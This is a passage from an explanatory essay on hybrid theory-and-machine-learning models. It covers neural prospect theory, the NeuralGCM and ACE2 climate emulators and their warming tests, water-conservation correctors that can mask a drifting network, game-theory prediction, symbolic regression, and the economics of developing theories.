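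Neural prospect theory predicted new choices slightly better than neural expected utility, and better than prospect theory with the usual formulas. But *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* reports that the established theories left a lot of variation unexplained even with learned curves, so the choice of formula was not the only problem. The team then relaxed the theories' restrictions one after another. The best account was a mixture of older theories, in which the curves depend on features of the gamble such as its largest and smallest prizes and its spread. An ordinary neural network might have predicted choices equally well, but it would not have shown which restriction had failed.

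A theory with learned curves can fit more kinds of behaviour, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Liang suggests measuring the theory's restrictiveness as well as its accuracy.

Researchers can also use theory to choose the inputs and let a flexible algorithm learn the equation. Liang describes a 2017 study by Plonsky and colleagues that predicted choices between two lotteries. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference between the average payouts, to the raw prizes and probabilities cut the squared error by more than 70%. Adding thirteen more inputs from the psychological literature, including measures of regret, cut the remaining error by another 37%. With enough data, a flexible algorithm could have learned all of these inputs from the prizes and probabilities alone.

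### Known equations of motion and learned clouds

NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model from Google, applies the same idea to the atmosphere. It keeps the known equations for the large-scale movement of air and uses a network in place of the usual approximate formulas for smaller processes. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes how it combines the two. If $x$ is the state of the atmosphere, $D(x)$ is the rate of change that the known equations give and $N_\theta(x)$ is the network's estimate of everything else, then one short step is roughly

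$$x(t+\Delta t) \approx x(t) + \Delta t\,\big[D(x) + N_\theta(x)\big]$$

The network handles processes such as clouds, radiation and rain. The whole model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any constant would alter the forecast. Engineers can therefore train the network on errors in forecasts of up to five days, instead of on clouds in isolation.

The equations of motion will still hold in a warmer climate, but the network has learned only from recent weather. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested the combination by making the sea between 1 and 4°C warmer everywhere. They treat 3 and 4°C as outside the training conditions, because the temperature of the sea rarely varies by more than 2°C from year to year in most regions. In 36-year simulations, the global averages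 were as follows:

| Response per degree of sea warming | Physics-based models, +4°C | NeuralGCM, +2°C | NeuralGCM, +4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | +1.05°C | +0.97°C | +0.75°C |
| Precipitation | +3.4% | +4.2% | +4.1% |

These are respectable results for a model that was not trained on seas this warm, though the air warmed too little at +4°C. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of land feedbacks. The pattern of the changes was less reliable. The southern hemisphere's westerly jet moved towards the equator in NeuralGCM, whereas it moved towards the pole in the physics-based models.

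NeuralGCM's stratosphere also cooled too much in the tropics. The real stratosphere has cooled in recent decades mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone fell. Neither is an input to NeuralGCM, so the network probably learned to associate the cooling with a warmer sea. The emulator ACE made a similar mistake when sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in its training data. Correct equations of motion did not protect NeuralGCM from it, because the mistake was probably in the learned part. (All of these comparisons are with other models, since nobody has observations of a sea 4°C warmer.)

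A hybrid is not always better than a pure learner. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid NeuralGCM and ACE2, a later version of ACE that has no built-in equations of motion, against the regional warming that occurred between 1981 and 2014. ACE2 did as well as NeuralGCM or better, particularly on how warming varied with height outside the tropics. Neither model reproduced the drying of the American Southwest or the rise in its heat extremes.

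This was, however, a poor test of whether the equations help when conditions differ greatly from the training data, because all of those years were in NeuralGCM's training data and more than half were in ACE2's. ACE2 also received carbon dioxide as an input, which may have helped it.

### Forcing a network to obey a conservation law

Chen and colleagues held NeuralGCM's global average surface pressure fixed to keep their long simulations stable. Modellers often impose physical laws on a network in this way. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss whenever the output breaks the law. A hard constraint uses a corrector, a formula that adjusts the output so that the law holds exactly.

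Another option is to calculate one quantity from the others. *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* describes a version of NeuralGCM in which a network predicts the rain and the model sets evaporation to whatever value conserves water.

Emulators such as ACE2 predict both quantities and then correct the rain. Over any period, the water held in the air must increase by evaporation minus rain. If $E$ is the predicted global evaporation, $\Delta W$ the predicted increase in the water held in the air and $P$ the predicted global rain, the corrector multiplies the rain everywhere by

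$$r = \frac{E - \Delta W}{P}$$

Suppose $E$ is 100 and $\Delta W$ is 0. If the network predicts 98 units of rain, the corrector raises them by about 2%. If it predicts 50 units in the same places, the corrector doubles them. The corrected forecast is the same in both cases, so scoring only that forecast during training cannot reveal that the network's own rain has nearly halved.

Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, found this fault in their own emulator. They were training it further with a water corrector switched on:

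| Measure | At the start | After 18 passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correction needed | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Error in global rain before correction | −4.0% | −19.8% |
| Error in global rain after correction | −1.7% | −0.5% |

The water budget balanced at every step, and the corrected total became more accurate. Anyone who checked only the finished forecasts would have thought training was going well.

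The team then scored the network's rain before correction and added a penalty of $(r-1)^2$. The correction fell below 1% within one more pass and stayed near zero for the next 64 passes. In a separate comparison, either change alone prevented the drift, although the researchers ran each version only once.

Chapman and colleagues did not establish why the rain drifted down instead of up, and they have not shown that the corrected forecasts got worse. They worry that the single multiplier cannot move rain that the network has put in the wrong place. A corrector also removes a warning sign, because it balances the budget even when the network is wrong, so they recommend tracking the size of the correction. ACE2 uses the same kind of water corrector, but its published checks cover only corrected output, so they cannot show whether ACE2 has the same fault.

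Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, asked whether a network comes to depend on its corrector. (Tianyu Zhang is not the Zhang who led the study of record-breaking weather.) They trained some copies of ACE2 further with the corrector and some without it, then ran every copy with the corrector on and off. With it off, the copies that had trained with it compared with the others as follows:

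| Forecast length | Difference in rain error |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 60% larger |
| 72 hours | 7% larger |
| 10 days | 13% smaller |
| 30 days | 16% smaller |

Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that the disadvantage would grow with time, but the opposite happened. This result is based on three copies of each kind, and at ten days it held only for rain, while temperature errors were about 12% larger.

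Scoring the uncorrected rain during training helped here too. Across nine copies, the 72-hour result went from 4.9% worse to 4.4% better, and the corrected 24-hour forecasts improved slightly.

Networks depended much more on the corrector in a simpler system, the heat equation. With the corrector off, networks trained with it had about 27 times the error of networks trained without it. Switching it back on removed 93% of that error, while an adjustment of the same size with no physical meaning slightly increased the error.

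Correctors are still useful. When ACE2 was trained and run without one, it predicted negative rain over about a third of the globe. But exact conservation shows only that the corrector works, so a modeller has to look at the uncorrected output to find out what the network has learned.

### Using a learner to find what a theory misses

The hybrids described so far leave the theory unchanged. A flexible learner can also help people improve the theory, as Centaur did with the rule for choosing between two products.

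Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tried this on games in which two people each choose one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. They gathered 86 such games from six earlier papers and tried to predict the most popular action in each. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The simple theory mentioned earlier, that people pick the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who moves at random, was right in 72% of the games. A decision tree that used features of each action was right in 77%.

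The researchers then looked at the nine games that the tree got right and the theory got wrong. In one of them, the payoffs to the player making the choice were:

| Action | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C | Average | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 21 | 38.7 | 81% |
| B | 41 | 0 | 40 | 27.0 | 6% |
| C | 40 | 100 | 0 | 46.7 | 13% |

The theory predicts C, but C can pay nothing, and most people chose the safer A. In all nine games, the popular action paid slightly less on average, but its payoff varied less. Fudenberg and Liang therefore added one constant for risk aversion, raising every payoff to the power $\alpha$ before taking the average. The best value of $\alpha$ was about 0.625, which gives A an average of 9.7 and C an average of 9.3. Adding this single readable constant closed the gap, and the amended theory was right in 79% of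 the games.

On new data from 200 games with random payoffs, the amended theory was right 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a decision tree.

But it was right in only 38% of the games that Fudenberg and Liang's algorithm designed to make it fail, little better than guessing. A decision tree trained on such games was right in 67%. That tree was too complicated to interpret, but a version with just two questions suggested a pattern. People often chose their part of a Pareto-dominant Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of actions where neither player gains by switching alone and both do better than at any other such pair. In one game, both players get 90 if both choose the first action, but the second action has a slightly higher average payoff against a random opponent.

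This suggested a hybrid model that uses decision trees to choose between the amended theory and the equilibrium rule for each game. The hybrid predicted better than either theory alone. At least one of the two theories was right in 445 of the 486 games, so always choosing the better one would give 92% accuracy.

The researchers arrived at risk aversion because the nine games had risk in common. Those games could not have shown how people coordinate, which became visible only in games designed to make the amended theory fail. When researchers repair a theory using its failures, the failures they have collected therefore limit how general it can be.

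Liang describes a program by Mullainathan and Rambachan that searches for choices a theory cannot explain. Applied to expected utility theory, it found the Allais paradox, a famous counterexample, and others that nobody had documented. People did violate the theory when researchers tested them on the program's examples. The program doesn't explain why people choose as they do, so somebody still has to propose a change to the theory.

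### Searching for the formula itself

Symbolic regression automates part of that job. A typical program starts with random formulas made from the inputs, constants, and operations such as addition, division and square roots. It fits the constants to the data, keeps the formulas that fit best for their length, alters and recombines them, and repeats. It usually returns the most accurate formula found at each length.

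The pendulum shows what can happen. Suppose a program receives ten exact measurements at lengths from 0.1 m to 1 m and considers these candidates, where every number, variable and operation counts as one part:

| Formula for the period $T$ | Parts | Typical error on the data | Prediction at 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.43$ | 1 | 0.43 s | 1.4 s |
| $2.006\sqrt{L}$ | 4 | almost zero | 4.0 s |
| $0.62 + 1.47L$ | 5 | 0.06 s | 6.5 s |
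| $(0.378 + 3.243L)/(1 + 0.812L)$ | 11 | 0.01 s | 3.1 s |

The second formula is the right one, and the program recovers it without Newton's laws. But a student with a stopwatch could not measure a hundredth of a second, and so could not tell the second formula from the last one, which is wrong by almost a second at 4 m. With those measurements, the program would choose correctly only because it favors short formulas. Favoring short formulas has worked well in physics, but it is an assumption with less support in the study of people.

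The search's results also depend on the data it is given. When researchers applied it to the erratic forces predicted by the orbit network, it returned a different wrong law for each sample.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applied a formula search to 8,931 of the choice problems from Peterson's project. The search rediscovered expected utility as a formula of complexity 14 and prospect theory as one of complexity 30. The prospect theory formula predicted people's preferences with 82.4% accuracy, about the same as the 82.33% for the neural version, which learned its curves from data. The best model, at complexity 38, kept the curves of prospect theory but made the choice depend on each lottery's advantages over the other. PySR, a leading general-purpose formula-search program, had difficulty finding anything meaningful among up to 36 inputs.

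*OptScientist* (2026) uses an AI agent to choose the inputs. The agent draws on existing theories of decision-making to propose quantities that might matter to the problem, such as expected reward, ambiguity and the payoff from the option a person passed up last time. Another model then searches for an equation that links them. One combination it selected was the difference between the payoff a person received and the one they passed up, which is roughly a measure of regret.

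Language models can propose explanations in words too. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained one to reason about risky choices before predicting them, then listed the mechanisms it used. Prospect theory appeared in 113 problems and expected utility in 19. The model evidently drew on existing theories, and naming prospect theory achieves much less than producing a testable equation.

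These results provide little evidence of how the formulas perform outside the training range. OptScientist's developers split their 510,000 observations at random, so their test measures accuracy on familiar kinds of choice. The 44 groups of people who valued lotteries provide some indirect evidence. Expected utility and prospect theory had smaller worst-case errors than a random forest when applied to a new group. An equation makes the same predictions whether a person or a program found it, so a search that rediscovers either theory should get a formula that carries over about as well. There is no such evidence for the new formula of complexity 38, whose extra parts may describe how people choose or only those 8,931 problems.

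### What a theory costs

Building a theory takes skilled people a long time, and they may fail. A flexible learner can be useful within days, but often has to start again when the problem changes. Suppose a theory costs $C$ to develop and $b$ to apply to each new problem, while a fresh learner costs $a$ per problem for data and training. If both would work, the theory is cheaper once the number of problems exceeds

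$$n = \frac{C}{a - b}$$

If a theory costs 180,000 dollars to develop and 1,000 to apply to each problem, while a learner costs 10,000 per problem, the theory is cheaper for more than 20 problems. A start-up that needs more sales within six months has only one problem and should probably run A/B tests. A government that will set school subsidies for decades has many problems, and it also has more to lose from a wrong prediction, which the formula doesn't include.

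Hybrids are attractive partly because someone else has already done the work of developing the theory ($C$). Google's engineers could use the known equations of motion, and Peterson's team could use prospect theory.

AI that writes theories should reduce $C$, but this does not by itself favour theory, because AI also makes flexible learners cheaper to build. If AI cut $C$ in this example to 45,000 dollars, the theory would break even after five problems. If the cost of a fresh learner also fell to 2,000 dollars, the theory would take 45 problems to break even.

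The proposals may also lack originality. Liang notes that a language model learns from the existing literature and may be confined to it. In one study Liang describes, language models searched for instrumental variables, which here are factors that affect people's earnings only by changing how long they stay in school. The models produced standard answers, such as the distance to the nearest college, and new ones, such as campus crime rates. Experts rated the new ones as slightly less valid. This is encouraging for routine theoretical work, but the models may have reproduced the standard answers from their training data.

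Testing formulas will likely become more work than finding them. A program that tries millions of formulas will find some that fit by luck, much as Google's engineers found that searches about basketball rose and fell with the flu. The more formulas it tries, the more fresh data researchers need to test them, preferably collected under conditions unlike those behind the original data.

In some fields those data are cheap. Fudenberg and Liang tested their amended theory on 200 new games by paying 550 people an average of 93 cents each, about 510 dollars in total. An AI system that could propose theories and pay for experiments like this could go through many rounds in a week, which would shift the balance between theory and flexible learning a long way towards theory. Testing Mexico's school subsidy, by contrast, took a national programme and two years. And even if AI proposed theories faster,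 modellers of the climate in 2080 would be just as short of observations to test them on.
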